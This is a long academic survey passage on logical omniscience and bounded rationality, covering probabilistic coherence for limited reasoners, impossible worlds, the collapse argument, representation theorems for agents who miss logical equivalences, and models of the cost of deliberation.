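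In *What Kind of Uncertainty Is That?* (2012), Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane conclude that uncertainty about a settled mathematical claim is a departure from coherence, and that the remedy is to change how we use the theory, not to relax it. They propose measuring how incoherent a limited agent is. One measure is the largest loss that a bookmaker could guarantee, divided by the total face value of the tickets. With credences of 0.75 in A and 0.30 in not-A, an agent loses 5 dollars on tickets with a total face value of 200 dollars, a rate of 2.5%. With credence 1/2 in the false value of the remote digit, it loses 50 dollars on a 100-dollar ticket, a rate of 50%.

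The measure at least ranks a credence of 1/2 above a blind guess, which has a rate of either 0 or 100%. But it makes a sensible credence in the digit look far worse than a simple failure to add two numbers. It also doesn't account for how hard the incoherence is to find, and an agent that cannot compute the digit cannot work out its own rate.

### Logical claims as basic sentences

Personal Probabilism specifies which logical facts an agent may doubt, but a scientist may also want credences about those facts. Before his 1915 calculation, Einstein could have asked how likely it was that general relativity (H) entailed the observed motion of Mercury (E). If he has credences only in H and E, nothing in the model corresponds to learning that H entails E. Ruling out the world in which H is true and E is false would not represent this learning. Einstein was already certain of E, as Pettigrew points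 out, so that world had probability 0 and removing it would leave his credences unchanged.

Daniel Garber's solution, from 1983, was to add "H entails E" to the language as a new basic sentence. The probability calculus treats it like any other claim that might be true or false. One extra condition connects it to its parts: there is no probability on worlds where H and "H entails E" are true but E is false. Suppose the agent is certain of E and spreads its probability like this:

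| H | "H entails E" | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| true | true | 0.3 |
| true | false | 0.1 |
| false | true | 0.2 |
| false | false | 0.4 |

The reasoner's credence in H is 0.4. When it learns that H entails E, it keeps only the rows in which that sentence is true. Its credence in H rises to 0.3/0.5 = 0.6, so the old evidence now supports the theory through ordinary conditioning.

The extra condition does not guarantee that the credence in H rises, though. If the four probabilities are 0.1, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.2, the credence again starts at 0.4 but falls to 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. Garber showed that a coherent agent can learn from a derivation in this way, but not that it should. His agent no longer has to know every entailment of physics and mathematics, but it still has to know all of propositional logic, including any tautology built from the new sentences.

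Gaifman returned to the subject in 2004, in *Reasoning with Limited Resources and Assigning Probabilities to Arithmetical Statements*. His agent has credences over the limited set of sentences it is currently considering, and coherence is a local requirement: the agent has to respect only the logical relations it can establish within that set. If the set contains "the digit is 1", "the digit is 0" and "exactly one of these is true", the agent can give the first two a credence of 1/2 each, because the set doesn't include the steps of the calculation that would settle which is true.

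As the agent considers more sentences, it may find a proof that was unavailable before and have to change its credences. This seems a realistic picture of how mathematicians work. But the agent's logical obligations then depend mostly on which sentences are in its stock, and the probability axioms do not determine that choice. An agent can avoid almost any logical obligation by not considering the lemma that would create it. If the stock is large, working out what follows within it can be as hard as any other problem in propositional logic.

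### Impossible worlds and the collapse argument

A more general approach assigns probabilities to impossible worlds, which are sets of sentences treated as ways things might be even though they are logically inconsistent or incomplete. Hacking's personally possible worlds already include some of these. Some philosophers take impossible worlds to be as real and concrete as our own, while others construct them out of facts or sentences. Pettigrew stays neutral because his theory requires only that each world make each sentence to which the agent assigns a credence either true or false.

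The important question is which impossible worlds to admit. If every assignment of truth values counts as a world, an agent may doubt even trivial equivalences, but excluding all impossible worlds makes the agent logically omniscient again. *Ignorance with(out) Grasping* describes the task as finding the right balance.

An obvious compromise is to exclude only the blatantly impossible worlds, such as those where A and "if A then B" are true and B is false. Bjerring argued in 2013 that this cannot work, and he and Skipper later used the argument against Bayesian versions of the idea. It is easiest to follow on a chain of sentences:

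p1, p1→p2, p2→p3, and so on up to p999→p1000.

Each arrow means "if ... then". Suppose the agent is certain of all these premises, and consider a world where they are all true but p1000 is false. Since p1 is true and p1000 is false, one of the sentences from p1 to p1000 must be the first false one. If it is, say, p638, then p637 and p637→p638 are true but p638 is false. The world violates a single easy step, so it is blatantly impossible and the compromise has already excluded it. p1000 is therefore true at every remaining world where the premises are true, and the agent must be certain of it.

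A proof is a sequence of steps, each of which is easy on its own, so excluding every world that violates an easy step excludes every world where the axioms are true and a theorem is false, however long the proof. Keeping some worlds that violate easy steps allows the agent to be certain of p1 and p1→p2 and still doubt p2, which is the sort of incompetence that the compromise was meant to rule out.

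Uncertainty about the premises does weaken the argument. Suppose the agent's credence is 0.99 in p1 and in each of the next hundred conditionals. Its doubts about these 101 premises, 0.01 each, add up to 1.01, so the probability axioms allow any credence in p101, even 0. But the axioms of logic and arithmetic are supposed to be certain, and if they have probability 1, there is no doubt to accumulate, however long the proof.

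The chain is also a problem for Personal Probabilism. Pettigrew considers the objection that this view demands too much by requiring agents to be certain of every sentence that is true at all of their personally possible worlds, since they might not realise that a sentence is true at all of them. He replies that this is the case only if the agent's own thinking has excluded every world where the sentence is false, and that this "cannot happen without you realising it".

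That seems doubtful for the chain. Suppose the agent learns p1 and each conditional separately, and comes to understand what each conditional means. It never learns p1000 directly, but together these lessons exclude every world in which p1000 is false. Personal Probabilism then requires the agent to be certain of p1000 before it has put the lessons together. One could insist that the last of these worlds stays personally possible until the agent has derived p1000. But then learning several things would no longer simply remove every world that any of them rules out, which is how learning works in Pettigrew's model.

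### Requiring only modus ponens

Mercier and colleagues, who also suggest using impossible worlds, propose to require only that P(B | A, A→B) = 1. An agent that has learned A and that A implies B could then conclude B by modus ponens, without knowing all the theorems of PA.

If every axiom has probability 1, this modest requirement forces every theorem to have probability 1 too. Logicians can formulate PA so that modus ponens is the only rule of inference and everything else is an axiom. Suppose two lines of a proof, A and A→B, each have probability 1. The worlds where at least one of them is false then have total probability 0, so both are true with probability 1. Since P(B | A, A→B) = 1, B also has probability 1. Each line of a proof is either an axiom or follows from two earlier lines in this way, so every line, including the theorem, has probability 1.

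A program can still meet this requirement by giving probability 1 to every sentence, including contradictions, but such probabilities are useless. If we add the rule that P(not-φ) = 1 − P(φ), refutable sentences get probability 0. No program can then compute the function, because no program can give every provable sentence a probability above 1/2 and every refutable sentence a probability below 1/2.

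The requirement is harmless if the axioms are not certain. Consider a random process that goes through all the sentences from the shortest to the longest and gives each one a truth value:

1. If the sentence is a negation, give it the opposite value to the sentence it negates.
2. If it has the form A→B, and A is already true and B is already false, make it false.
3. Otherwise, toss a fair coin.

Every world this process produces satisfies modus ponens, because A→B is never true when A is true and B is false. The probability of a sentence depends on finitely many coin tosses, so a program can calculate it. The agent can condition on any finite set of sentences with positive probability. Modus ponens then adds only finitely many conclusions, because B is always part of A→B. The agent becomes certain of each of p2 to p1000 once it has learned the whole chain.

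But this agent has credence 1/2 in "if A then A", because a coin toss decides that sentence. Even after learning it, the agent has to learn "if B then B" separately. We would like it to be certain of such sentences from the start, which means giving probability 1 to some axioms of logic. However, if it is certain of all their instances and of the axioms of arithmetic, it is certain of every theorem. So we have to decide which axioms the agent should already accept, where before we had to decide which worlds are blatantly impossible.

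### Limiting the number of steps

Skipper and Bjerring's own answer to the collapse argument, published in 2020, separates what an agent believes now from what it can infer with limited effort. Suppose an agent can take three steps of reasoning and is certain of the premises in the chain. It counts as competent if it can become certain of p4 by reasoning from p1 in three steps. It need not be able to reach p1000. Its present credences do not have to be closed even under one step, so the collapse argument lacks a premise it needs. We can still criticise the employee who missed what the absent bicycle meant, because she could easily have inferred it.

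Pettigrew objects to the idealisations behind a step limit, which assumes that logical learning consists of following the rules of some deductive system and that the agent can manage deductions up to a precise length. Real people also learn logical truths from teachers, diagrams and truth tables. The number of steps in a proof is also a poor guide to how hard it is to find. With ten applicable rules at each point, there are ten billion ways to take ten steps, and an agent limited to ten steps may use them all on a derivation that doesn't reach the intended conclusion.

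The account also leaves the agent's credences in more remote claims largely open. If an agent cannot derive a claim about a remote digit of π from the axioms within the step limit, the limit allows it to have credence 1/2 or 9/10 in that claim. Pettigrew sees the two projects as complementary, because Skipper and Bjerring describe how an agent arrives at a logical truth and he describes how it should then change its credences.

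### Limiting the depth of supposition

Marcelo D'Agostino and others instead limit how many suppositions an agent can nest inside one another. *Rational Beliefs Real Agents Can Have* (2017) proposes the resulting "depth-bounded" logics as the basis for norms of belief that realistic agents could follow. In one puzzle that requires supposition, Jack is looking at Anne and Anne is looking at George. Jack is married and George is not. Is a married person looking at an unmarried one? The answer is yes, though most people want to know first whether Anne is married. If we suppose she is, then she is looking at George, who is unmarried. If we suppose she is not, then Jack, who is married, is looking at her.

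To solve the puzzle, one has to suppose something one does not know, work out what follows, and then do the same for the opposite supposition. This is a deduction of depth 1. At depth 0, an agent may use only information it actually holds. At depth 2, it may make a further supposition inside the first, and so on. *A Logic-based Tractable Approximation of Probability* (2022) reports that deduction is tractable at every fixed depth, meaning the time required grows at a manageable rate with the size of the problem. With no limit on depth, this becomes ordinary propositional logic.

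The agent can work through the long chain without supposing anything. From p1 and p1→p2 it gets p2, which it then holds as information and can use for the next step. So an agent of depth 0 that has all the premises must accept p1000. The first half of the collapse argument, that closure under an easy step is closure under any number of such steps, therefore holds in this logic. The logic avoids omniscience because reasoning by cases does not count as an easy step. Even "p or not-p" is beyond depth 0, since one establishes it by supposing p and then supposing not-p.

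*A Logic-based Tractable Approximation of Probability* gives such an agent a belief function B_k for each depth k instead of ordinary probabilities. If φ and ψ are incompatible, B_k(φ or ψ) may differ from B_k(φ) + B_k(ψ), and the difference disappears only in the limit, as k grows. For example, an agent may know that the remote digit is 0 or 1 but have no information in favour of either value. It can then have belief 1 in "0 or 1" and belief 0 in each value. A lack of information about a claim is therefore not treated as information about its negation.

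These logics still idealise the agent. It never forgets a premise, and it draws every conclusion available at its depth, so a chain of a million steps is no harder for it in principle than a chain of two. The logic does not determine which depth k is right for a given person or machine. Depth-bounded Boolean logic also covers only "and", "or", "not" and similar connectives, so it does not deal with claims about all numbers, such as Goldbach's conjecture.

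Giving up additivity also makes it harder to choose. If the agent has belief 0 in each value of the digit, the bet on the digit could be worth anything from 0 to 1, so the agent cannot tell from this range whether to prefer a guaranteed 0.6. A cautious agent could value the bet at the lowest figure, 0, and take the 0.6. But it would then also prefer a guaranteed 0.1 to the bet, which seems far too cautious for what looks like an even chance of winning 1.

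## Decision rules for choosers who miss logical equivalences

Beliefs that allow a bet on a remote digit of π to be worth anything from 0 to 1 give an agent little help in choosing. Economists usually work in the other direction, inferring an agent's beliefs and values from its choices. This approach is attractive here because it does not require deciding beforehand what a limited agent's credences should look like.

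### From preferences to utilities and credences

A representation theorem shows that if an agent's preferences satisfy certain axioms, the agent chooses as if it were maximising expected utility. The best-known one, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, covers gambles with known chances. Lopez-Wild (2024), in *A Computable von Neumann-Morgenstern Representation Theorem*, gives its axioms as follows:

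1. The agent can rank any two gambles, and if it likes Q at least as much as P and R at least as much as Q, it likes R at least as much as P.
2. If the agent likes Q at least as much as P, it likes a coin toss between Q and R at least as much as the same coin toss between P and R. This is the independence axiom.
3. No gamble is infinitely better or worse than another. If Q ranks between P and R, some mixture of P and R is no better than Q and some other mixture is no worse.

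An agent satisfies these axioms if and only if there is a utility function whose expected value it maximises. Suppose the agent prefers a holiday to a concert ticket and the ticket to getting nothing. To find the function, we can assign a utility of 1 to the holiday and 0 to getting nothing. At some probability, the agent will be indifferent between the ticket and a gamble that yields the holiday with that probability and otherwise nothing. If that probability is 0.7, the ticket has a utility of 0.7.

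Leonard Savage's theorem covers gambles whose chances the agent does not know, so it derives credences as well. Roughly, if the agent is indifferent between winning a prize if it rains and winning the same prize with a known chance of 60%, its credence in rain is 0.6.

Philosophers often use these theorems to justify the choice rule, arguing that if the axioms are reasonable requirements on preferences, then so is maximising expected utility. For this purpose, the axioms must be rules that it would be a mistake to break. Economists more often use the theorems to test whether people in fact maximise expected utility, which only requires the axioms to describe the agent.

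### Where the theorems assume omniscience

Savage's theory assumes logical omniscience through its definition of an act as a function from states of the world to outcomes. None of the axioms mentions logic. Lipman (1999), in *Decision Theory without Logical Omniscience*, illustrates this with a choice between 100 dollars and a box. The box is empty if the 10,000th digit of √2 is 1, and otherwise contains 200 dollars. If the digit is not 1, the box contains 200 dollars in every logically consistent state, so "take the box" and "receive 200 dollars" are the same function. The agent has to rank them equally because every act is as good as itself.

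One could keep Savage's theory and add some inconsistent states to it. Savage himself suspected in 1967 that improving the theory in this respect would lead to paradox, though he could not prove it, and Lipman has three objections to simply enlarging the set of states:

- An agent who can bet on any of the first 10,000 digits of √2 would need at least 100,000 states, though only one is truly possible. It would have to rank a vastly larger set of acts than before, which is odd in a theory of limited agents.
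- Some of the extra states are very strange. If the agent has failed to notice that a box contains 200 × 1 dollars, there must be a state in which 200 × 1 is not 200, and it is unclear what justifies including it.
- Savage's axioms require sensible preferences after any possible discovery. Nobody has sensible preferences about three envelopes after learning that a holds 10 dollars more than b, b holds 10 more than c, and c holds 10 more than a.

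### Deriving impossible states from preferences

Lipman therefore leaves the impossible states out of the agent's choices and derives them from its preferences, as Savage does with credences. His theory has four ingredients:

1. There is a set of pieces of information, such as sentences, and a rule for which collections of them are consistent.
2. The states are the largest consistent collections.
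3. The acts are functions from these consistent states to amounts of money.
4. For each consistent collection of information, there is a ranking of the acts. It represents what the agent prefers after receiving that information and thinking about it as much as it is going to.

Suppose a bag holds two balls, numbered 91 and 97, and somebody draws one at random. A woman can have either 7 dollars or a ticket that pays 10 dollars if the number is 97 and nothing if it is 91. She takes the ticket if she hears "the number is 97", but takes the 7 dollars if she hears "the number is prime". The two messages are equivalent here because 91 = 7 × 13, but she has not noticed.

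Ordinary expected utility cannot represent her, because both messages leave only the state in which 97 was drawn. Lipman proves that anyone who maximises expected utility over consistent states must respond identically to equivalent information. He traces this to treating a piece of information as the set of states in which it is true, so neither additive probabilities nor Bayes' rule is to blame. His solution is to add a state in which one message is true and the other false:

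| State | Probability | Ticket pays | "The number is prime" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97 drawn | 0.5 | 10 | true |
| 91 drawn and not prime | 0.25 | 0 | false |
| 91 drawn and prime | 0.25 | 0 | true |

If she hears that the number is 97, only the first row remains and the ticket is worth 10 dollars. If she hears that it is prime, the first and third rows remain. Her credence that the number is 97 is then 0.5/0.75 = 2/3, so the ticket is worth about 6.67 dollars and she prefers the 7 dollars.

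For the general theorem, Lipman calls two collections of information "recognised as equivalent" if they are logically equivalent and the agent has the same preferences after receiving either. A collection I is at least as informative to the agent as a collection J if the agent recognises I as equivalent either to J or to I and J combined. The main axiom, consistency, requires this relation to be transitive. It also requires that I is at least as informative as J exactly when I is at least as informative as each item in J taken alone.

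If preferences satisfy this axiom and a utility function represents each ranking, then the representation exists under a mild technical condition, which is met if, for instance, the language contains one contradiction. The agent then maximises expected utility over a set of states that includes all the consistent ones and possibly some impossible ones. Two collections are true in the same states exactly when the agent recognises them as equivalent.

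### What Lipman's axioms forbid

The consistency axiom does exclude some behaviour, including behaviour one would expect from a limited reasoner. Suppose an agent that hears A has time to work out B but nothing more, though it could work out C if it heard B. If it hears only A, it may never reach C, which violates transitivity. Lipman acknowledges that the axiom rules out reasoning with a fixed time limit, so his theory cannot represent the step-limited agents that Skipper and Bjerring describe. As in the collapse argument, the reason is that any set of states that respects each easy step also respects the whole chain of steps.

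Yet an agent satisfies the axiom whether they recognise every equivalence or only that each collection is equivalent to itself.

The theorem also places no restriction on what an act pays in an impossible state. In the table, the ticket pays nothing when 91 is drawn and prime, as its terms suggest. If the woman had taken the ticket after hearing "prime", we could represent her choice by letting the ticket pay 10 dollars in that state. She could even prefer a guaranteed 3 dollars to a guaranteed 7 after hearing "prime" and still satisfy Lipman's conditions, because the representation can give the 3-dollar option a large enough payoff in some impossible state. Lipman mentions restrictions on these payoffs as a topic for further work.

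Models with impossible states can also accommodate behaviour that has nothing to do with missed equivalences. Savage's sure-thing principle requires, roughly, that an agent who would prefer one act to another whether or not some event occurs also prefer it before finding out. Lipman shows that an agent who recognises every equivalence but violates this principle can still count as an expected-utility maximiser if the set of states is enlarged.

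Under the stronger assumption that the agent recognises every implication from one single statement to another, every impossible state is a union of intersections of consistent states. But this assumption excludes the woman in the example, who misses such an implication.

Lipman wanted a tractable model that economists might use to study advertising or why people prefer simple contracts, and flexibility is useful for that purpose. He also points out that it makes no sense to ask how a limited agent could carry out the calculations in the representation, because they merely describe what the agent manages to do. This also means we cannot use the representation to advise the agent, since we can construct it only once we know what the agent prefers.

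### Bets on sentences

The woman in Lipman's example can respond differently to equivalent messages but cannot rank equivalent bets differently. Bets on "the number is 97" and "the number is prime" pay the same in every consistent state, so Lipman treats them as the same act. Piermont and Zuazo-Garin (2020), in *Failures of Contingent Thinking*, avoid this restriction by letting agents choose between bets on sentences. Each bet consists of an amount of money and a list of sentences, and it pays that amount if at least one of the sentences is true.

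An agent perceives that φ implies ψ if adding φ to a bet on any list that contains ψ never changes the bet's value to the agent. Given the probabilities in the table, the woman values a $10 bet on "97" at $5 and one on "prime" at $7.50. Adding "prime" to a bet on "97" raises its value by $2.50, so she does not perceive that "prime" implies "97". Adding "97" to a bet on "prime" does not change its value, because she knows that 97 is prime.

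Piermont and Zuazo-Garin prove that a set of states can represent all the implications an agent perceives if the agent ranks bets transitively and ranks every bet as good as itself. The agent need not be able to compare every pair of bets. These conditions are so weak that they allow almost any pattern of logical error.

Their main example is an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, who described a politically active philosophy graduate called Linda to their subjects. Most subjects (85%) thought she was more likely to be a bank teller and active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller. Such people can be expected to pay more for a bet on "teller" or "teller and feminist" than for a bet on "teller" alone, although the two bets are logically equivalent.

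They might have read "teller" as "teller but not feminist", or "and" as "or". More bets can distinguish these explanations. Adding "teller" as another way to win a bet on "teller and feminist" makes the bet no better for someone who reads "and" as "or", but it does for someone who reads "teller" as "teller but not feminist".

Even so, bets do not show whether the logic or the probabilities are at fault. In a working-paper version of *Failures of Contingent Thinking*, Piermont and Zuazo-Garin (2021) consider a subject who gives "feminist" a probability of 3/4, "teller and feminist" 1/2 and "teller" 1/4. We can represent her either with ordinary probabilities and a state in which "teller and feminist" is true but "teller" is false, or with perfect logic and a likelihood measure that gives a set of states less weight than one of its subsets. *Hypothetical Expected Utility* (2021) notes that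 *Failures of Contingent Thinking* also does not determine a unique set of states. The January 2026 revision of *Failures of Contingent Thinking* does, however, identify a largest set and, in finite cases, a smallest one.

Most real choices involve several possible payoffs, and the agent's errors then make the rule less decisive. Suppose ticket A pays 4 if Linda is a teller and 2 if she is not. Ticket B pays 3 if "teller" or "teller and feminist" is true, and 1 if she is not a teller. A sound reasoner sees that A always pays 1 more. But in a state where "teller and feminist" is true and "teller" is false, both of ticket B's conditions are met, so it could pay either 3 or 1.

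Piermont and Zuazo-Garin assume that a cautious agent strictly prefers one act to another only if its lowest possible expected payoff exceeds the other's highest. If the agent gives "teller" a probability of 0.2 and the strange state 0.6, ticket A has an expected payoff of 2.4, while B's could be anything from 1.4 to 2.6. The agent therefore does not strictly prefer A, although A is better whatever happens.

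*Hypothetical Expected Utility* argues that flawed hypothetical reasoning necessarily violates independence, one of the standard axioms. This is a reason to doubt that independence describes limited agents, but it doesn't give them a better decision rule.

### One mind with many credence functions

In *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, Elga and Rayo (2021) want a theory that does assess decisions. In their main example, Professor Moriarty will set off a bomb unless John Watson solves a hard logic problem by noon. Seconds before noon, Watson learns that the answer is on a note within easy reach. Surely he may look at it, but standard theory implies that he should not. If his credences are coherent, he is already certain of the answer, so looking would take a little effort for no gain.

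We could let Watson have incoherent credences, including a low credence in the correct answer. As Elga and Rayo point out, he could also be more confident that it is sunny and windy than that it is sunny. It would also be unclear how to evaluate his options. Suppose a pianist can press a key with the ring finger of her left hand. "Use the second finger from the left" and "use the fourth finger from the right" describe the same option, but incoherent credences can give them different expected utilities. We would need a principled way to choose between the descriptions.

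Elga and Rayo instead give one agent several coherent credence functions. They compare two people trying to complete an English word with four blanks followed by MT. Both know the word "dreamt" and can spell it, but only one thinks of it. The other can access that knowledge when someone asks about "dreamt", but not when looking at the blanks. An access table represents this by listing types of choice situation, with a credence function for each. The agent should maximise expected utility according to the function for its current situation.

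These functions range over possible worlds, including worlds where words such as "and" have different meanings. Watson can therefore doubt a logically true sentence by doubting what it expresses. Local coherence limits these doubts by requiring that, in each situation, "and", "or" and "not" have their standard meanings for the sentences the agent is attending to. If Watson is attending to "it is sunny" and "it is windy", he cannot be more confident in their conjunction than in either sentence. The theory avoids the collapse argument because Watson respects different entailments as his attention moves, and no single credence function has to respect them all.

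The agent thinks by attending to new sentences. Each time it does so, the logical information that becomes obvious is made available throughout its table, and every credence function conditions on it. In another example, Moriarty offers Watson a £5 ticket that pays £100 if a complicated sentence about sun and wind is true. One part of the sentence is true exactly when it is sunny, another exactly when it is windy, and a third denies that it is both. By attending to the parts in turn, Watson discovers that the sentence is a contradiction.

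Whether he should do so also depends on expected utility. Suppose his initial credence in the sentence is 0.3 and he expects thinking to settle whether it is true. Buying immediately has an expected gain of 0.3 × £100 − £5 = £25. If he thinks first, he buys only if the sentence is true, with an expected gain of 0.3 × £95 = £28.50. He should therefore think if the effort costs him less than £3.50. Deciding whether to think also takes thought, and Elga and Rayo acknowledge that this threatens a regress.

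If Watson's initial credence is 0.99, the expected benefit of thinking is only 5 pence, so he may rationally buy a worthless ticket. Local coherence allows that credence while he attends only to the whole sentence, so the quality of the advice depends on the credences he already has.

Local coherence can also be too strict. In an example that Elga and Rayo credit to Sinan Dogramaci, a poker player attends to two propositions, with credence 4/52 that the card is an ace, 13/52 that it is a heart, and 1/52 that it is both. Local coherence requires the player's credence that at least one is true to be exactly 16/52, although we would often excuse a player who had not done the sum. Elga and Rayo describe their version as a toy model and expect the facts about what is obvious to people to be messy. Critics of fragmentation also worry that if the choice situations are too specific, an access table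 becomes a mere list of dispositions. Elga and Rayo want the table to be detailed enough to capture the agent's rational dispositions but still systematic.

### Computable preferences

Lopez-Wild keeps the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and asks what they require of an agent that is a computer program. The original theorem shows that a utility function exists, but with infinitely many possible outcomes it does not provide a way to calculate one. Lopez-Wild proves that a program can calculate it if the preferences are "computable continuous". This means that small changes in a gamble never cause sudden jumps in its ranking, and that for any simple gamble a program can list everything strictly better and another can list everything strictly worse. (A simple gamble has finitely many outcomes, drawn from a fixed list, with fractions as probabilities.)

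The programs eventually confirm any strict preference involving a simple gamble, but they may search forever if the agent is indifferent. Lopez-Wild also proves a converse: a computable utility function yields preferences of the required kind if the set of outcomes satisfies a further finiteness condition called computable compactness. Lopez-Wild leaves open whether the converse holds without this condition.

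The theorem also assumes that the agent knows the chances. The agent's preferences are over given probabilities, so it never has to assign any to arithmetical sentences. The theorem therefore does not conflict with the proof that no program can have coherent credences about all of arithmetic. Lopez-Wild suggests looking for a computable version of Savage's theorem, which would have to derive credences too. The impossibility proof would apply to that version if the agent could bet on every sentence of arithmetic.

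Lopez-Wild sets aside limits on time and memory, so the bet on the remote digit of π is not a hard choice for this agent.

The weaker theories offer little guidance on that bet to an agent that cannot wait. Lipman's axioms and those of Piermont and Zuazo-Garin are compatible with either betting on the digit or taking the guaranteed 0.6. Elga and Rayo's rule recommends the 0.6 if the agent's current credence that the digit is 1 is below 0.6, but local coherence permits a credence of either 1/2 or 9/10. Weakening the axioms to permit ignorance of the digit also removes the grounds for criticising a bad guess.

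## Counting the cost of thinking

A limited agent also has to decide how long to work on a problem before it chooses. In 1967 Savage complained that his theory would require people to compute remote digits of π no matter how much work it took. He asked whether the theory could allow for the cost of thinking or whether that would lead to paradox. Hacking replied the same year that the problem is "entirely general", since it concerns logical consequence and not just digits.

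### What a calculation is worth

Decision theory can already value information by comparing the agent's expected utility if it chooses now with its expected utility if it finds out first. The difference is the most the agent should pay to find out. Suppose a rented computer could calculate the digit of π, and the agent has credence 1/2 that the digit is 1. If the agent chooses now, it takes the guaranteed 0.6. If it runs the calculation first, it will bet when the digit is 1 and take the 0.6 otherwise, so its expected utility before paying for the calculation is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8. The calculation is worth running if it costs less than 0.2.

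The value changes with the agent's credence that the digit is 1:

| Credence | Choose now | Calculate first | Value of calculating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.84 | 0.24 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.96 | 0.06 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

A coherent agent is always in the top or bottom row. Under the standard theory it already has the answer, so the calculation has zero value. Likewise, according to the theory, Elga and Rayo's Watson should not bother looking at the note that would save him from the bomb. Savage made a slightly different complaint, that applying the theory requires a wasteful calculation.

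Thinking has positive value only for an incoherent agent, and that value then depends on a credence that the axioms do not determine. If the calculation costs 0.1, an agent with credence 1/2 should run it, while one with an unfounded credence of 0.9 should skip it and bet on the digit.

### Type II rationality and the regress

In 1971, I. J. Good defined "type II" rationality as "the maximization of expected utility taking into account deliberation costs" (quoted in Russell and Subramanian's *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*). Among other problems, he applied this definition to chess, where a program thinks by examining possible continuations of the game. On Russell and Subramanian's reading, a type II rational program with a fixed time for each move examines whichever continuations lead it to the best move it could find in that time.

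Selecting those continuations may take more computation than the search itself. Good proposed a fairly simple method, but Russell and Subramanian consider it far from optimal. They allow that he may have meant to describe the best general design for an agent, though he wrote about finding the right deliberation for each decision. For a single decision, the definition oddly implies that the best way to deliberate about one digit of π is to skip deliberation and make the right choice. This doesn't help an agent that doesn't know the digit.

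If the agent relies on its own credences instead, it faces a regress. Suppose it has credence 1/2 that the digit is 1 and thinks the calculation is equally likely to reduce its utility by 0.1 or 0.3. The average loss is 0.2, so calculating is no better than taking the 0.6 immediately. But if the agent could find out the loss beforehand, it would calculate only when the loss is 0.1, for an expected utility of 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.1) + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.65. Finding out the loss is therefore worth up to 0.05. But the agent may not know how hard that is either, so the same problem arises again. Thorstad's *Two paradoxes of bounded rationality* (2022) treats this regress as one of the paradoxes that arise when we build cognitive limits into a theory of rational choice. Mongin's *Does Optimization Imply Rationality?* discusses it while questioning whether an agent that optimises is thereby rational.

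Economists have their own reason to worry about the regress. If they explain imperfect choices by assuming that the agent uses the best decision procedure given the cost of thinking, they credit it with a perfect choice of procedure. Lipman (1991), in *How to Decide How to Decide How to*, argues that this assumption can be consistent. In his example, the agent can take 100 dollars or a gamble that pays nothing if a certain 500-digit number is prime and 200 dollars if it is not. He builds up a list of the agent's options:

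1. Start with the available actions, which are to take the 100 dollars or the gamble.
2. Add every way of reducing the agent's uncertainty about these actions, such as using a calculator or finding an approximation.
3. The agent may not know whether its calculator can handle the number, so add ways of dealing with that uncertainty, such as buying a book of algorithms or learning a programming language.
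4. Continue until every way of resolving the agent's uncertainty about the options on the list is itself on the list.

Lipman proves that such a complete list always exists, but an ordinary infinite series of rounds may not be enough to reach it. One may have to collect everything from rounds 1, 2, 3 and so on, and then start adding again, perhaps many times.

The economist uses these rounds to describe how the agent perceives its options, but the agent does not work through them. The economist then assumes that the agent picks the option it perceives to be best. Lipman thinks we have to assume this, because only whim could explain why someone would pass over the option that seemed best to them.

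This partly answers Savage, because it shows that a model can include the cost of thinking without contradiction. But it gives the agent no guidance on how likely the 500-digit number is to be prime, or on how long to spend finding out. It implies only that the agent will do whatever seems best to it, and Lipman places almost no restrictions on the agent's initial perception, which he calls its "gut-level view". That perception can include impossible states and can be badly wrong about which calculations are worth doing.

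### Choosing among costly algorithms

*Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents* (Halpern, Pass and Seeman, 2013) describes a model in which the agent chooses an algorithm, and its utility depends on both the algorithm's output and its cost. The cost can be running time, memory or the difficulty of thinking of the algorithm. In the main example, the agent sees a number and can either say whether it is prime or pass. A correct answer wins 1,000 dollars, a wrong answer loses 1,000 dollars, and passing wins 1 dollar. Many people without a computer would pass on all but the easiest numbers.

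The simplest version of the model cannot explain why they pass. If the agent chooses its algorithm after seeing the number, the best algorithm is always one that prints the right answer immediately and stops. One could make the agent choose before it sees the number, but it would still need to know how long each algorithm takes on each number. Halpern and colleagues therefore include impossible states, in which a composite number is prime or an algorithm stops sooner than it really does. The expected utility of an algorithm M is then

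EU(M) = Σ P(s, t) × u(s, t, output of M, cost of M), summed over all states s and inputs t,

where the output and cost are those that M has in state s on input t.

They also give a version with smaller stakes, in which a correct answer is worth 10 and a pass is worth 1. Running an algorithm subtracts nothing from the agent's utility if it finishes within 2^20 steps (about a million), and subtracts 10 otherwise. Suppose the agent is certain that a particular algorithm always answers correctly, and has credence 2/3 that it will finish in time. Running it has an expected utility of 2/3 × 10 + 1/3 × (10 − 10), or about 6.7, which is much better than passing. If the agent's credence were only 1/20, the expected utility would be 0.5 and the agent should pass.

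The model can also show how much an agent should pay for help with a calculation. In *I Don't Want to Think About it Now*, Halpern and Pass (2011) imagine a safe containing a secret number between 1 and 1,000. The number is worth a million dollars to the agent, and the safe's combination has 40 binary digits. Learning the first 20 digits would reduce the number of combinations to try from about a trillion to about a million. At one try per second, the agent would need at most 12 days instead of 35,000 years. Yet on the usual calculation the 20 digits are worth nothing, because they do not change the probability of any secret number.

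If the agent chooses among search procedures and loses utility for long searches, the usual formula gives a sensible answer. Suppose that opening the safe is worth 10, each try takes one step, and a search of more than 2^20 steps reduces the agent's utility by 10. Without help, the agent has about one chance in a million of finding the combination within 2^20 steps, so its expected utility is close to 0. With the first 20 digits, it can try every remaining combination in time and get 10, so the digits are worth almost 10.

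Halpern and Pass use the model to explain some behaviour that looks irrational, such as giving too much weight to early evidence. Suppose an agent has to guess whether a hidden bit is 0 or 1. A correct guess is worth 1, each signal about the bit is right 80% of the time, and reading a signal lowers the payoff by 0.1. The first signal is worth reading because it raises the chance of a correct guess from 0.5 to 0.8. If a second signal agrees with the first, the guess stays the same. If it disagrees, the agent is back at even odds and should read a third. Reading the second signal, and the third when needed, raises the chance of a correct guess to about 0.90 but lowers the payoff by another 0.13 on average, so the agent should stop after one signal and ignore the rest. Two people with slightly different initial opinions can also stop at different points in the same evidence and reach opposite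 conclusions.

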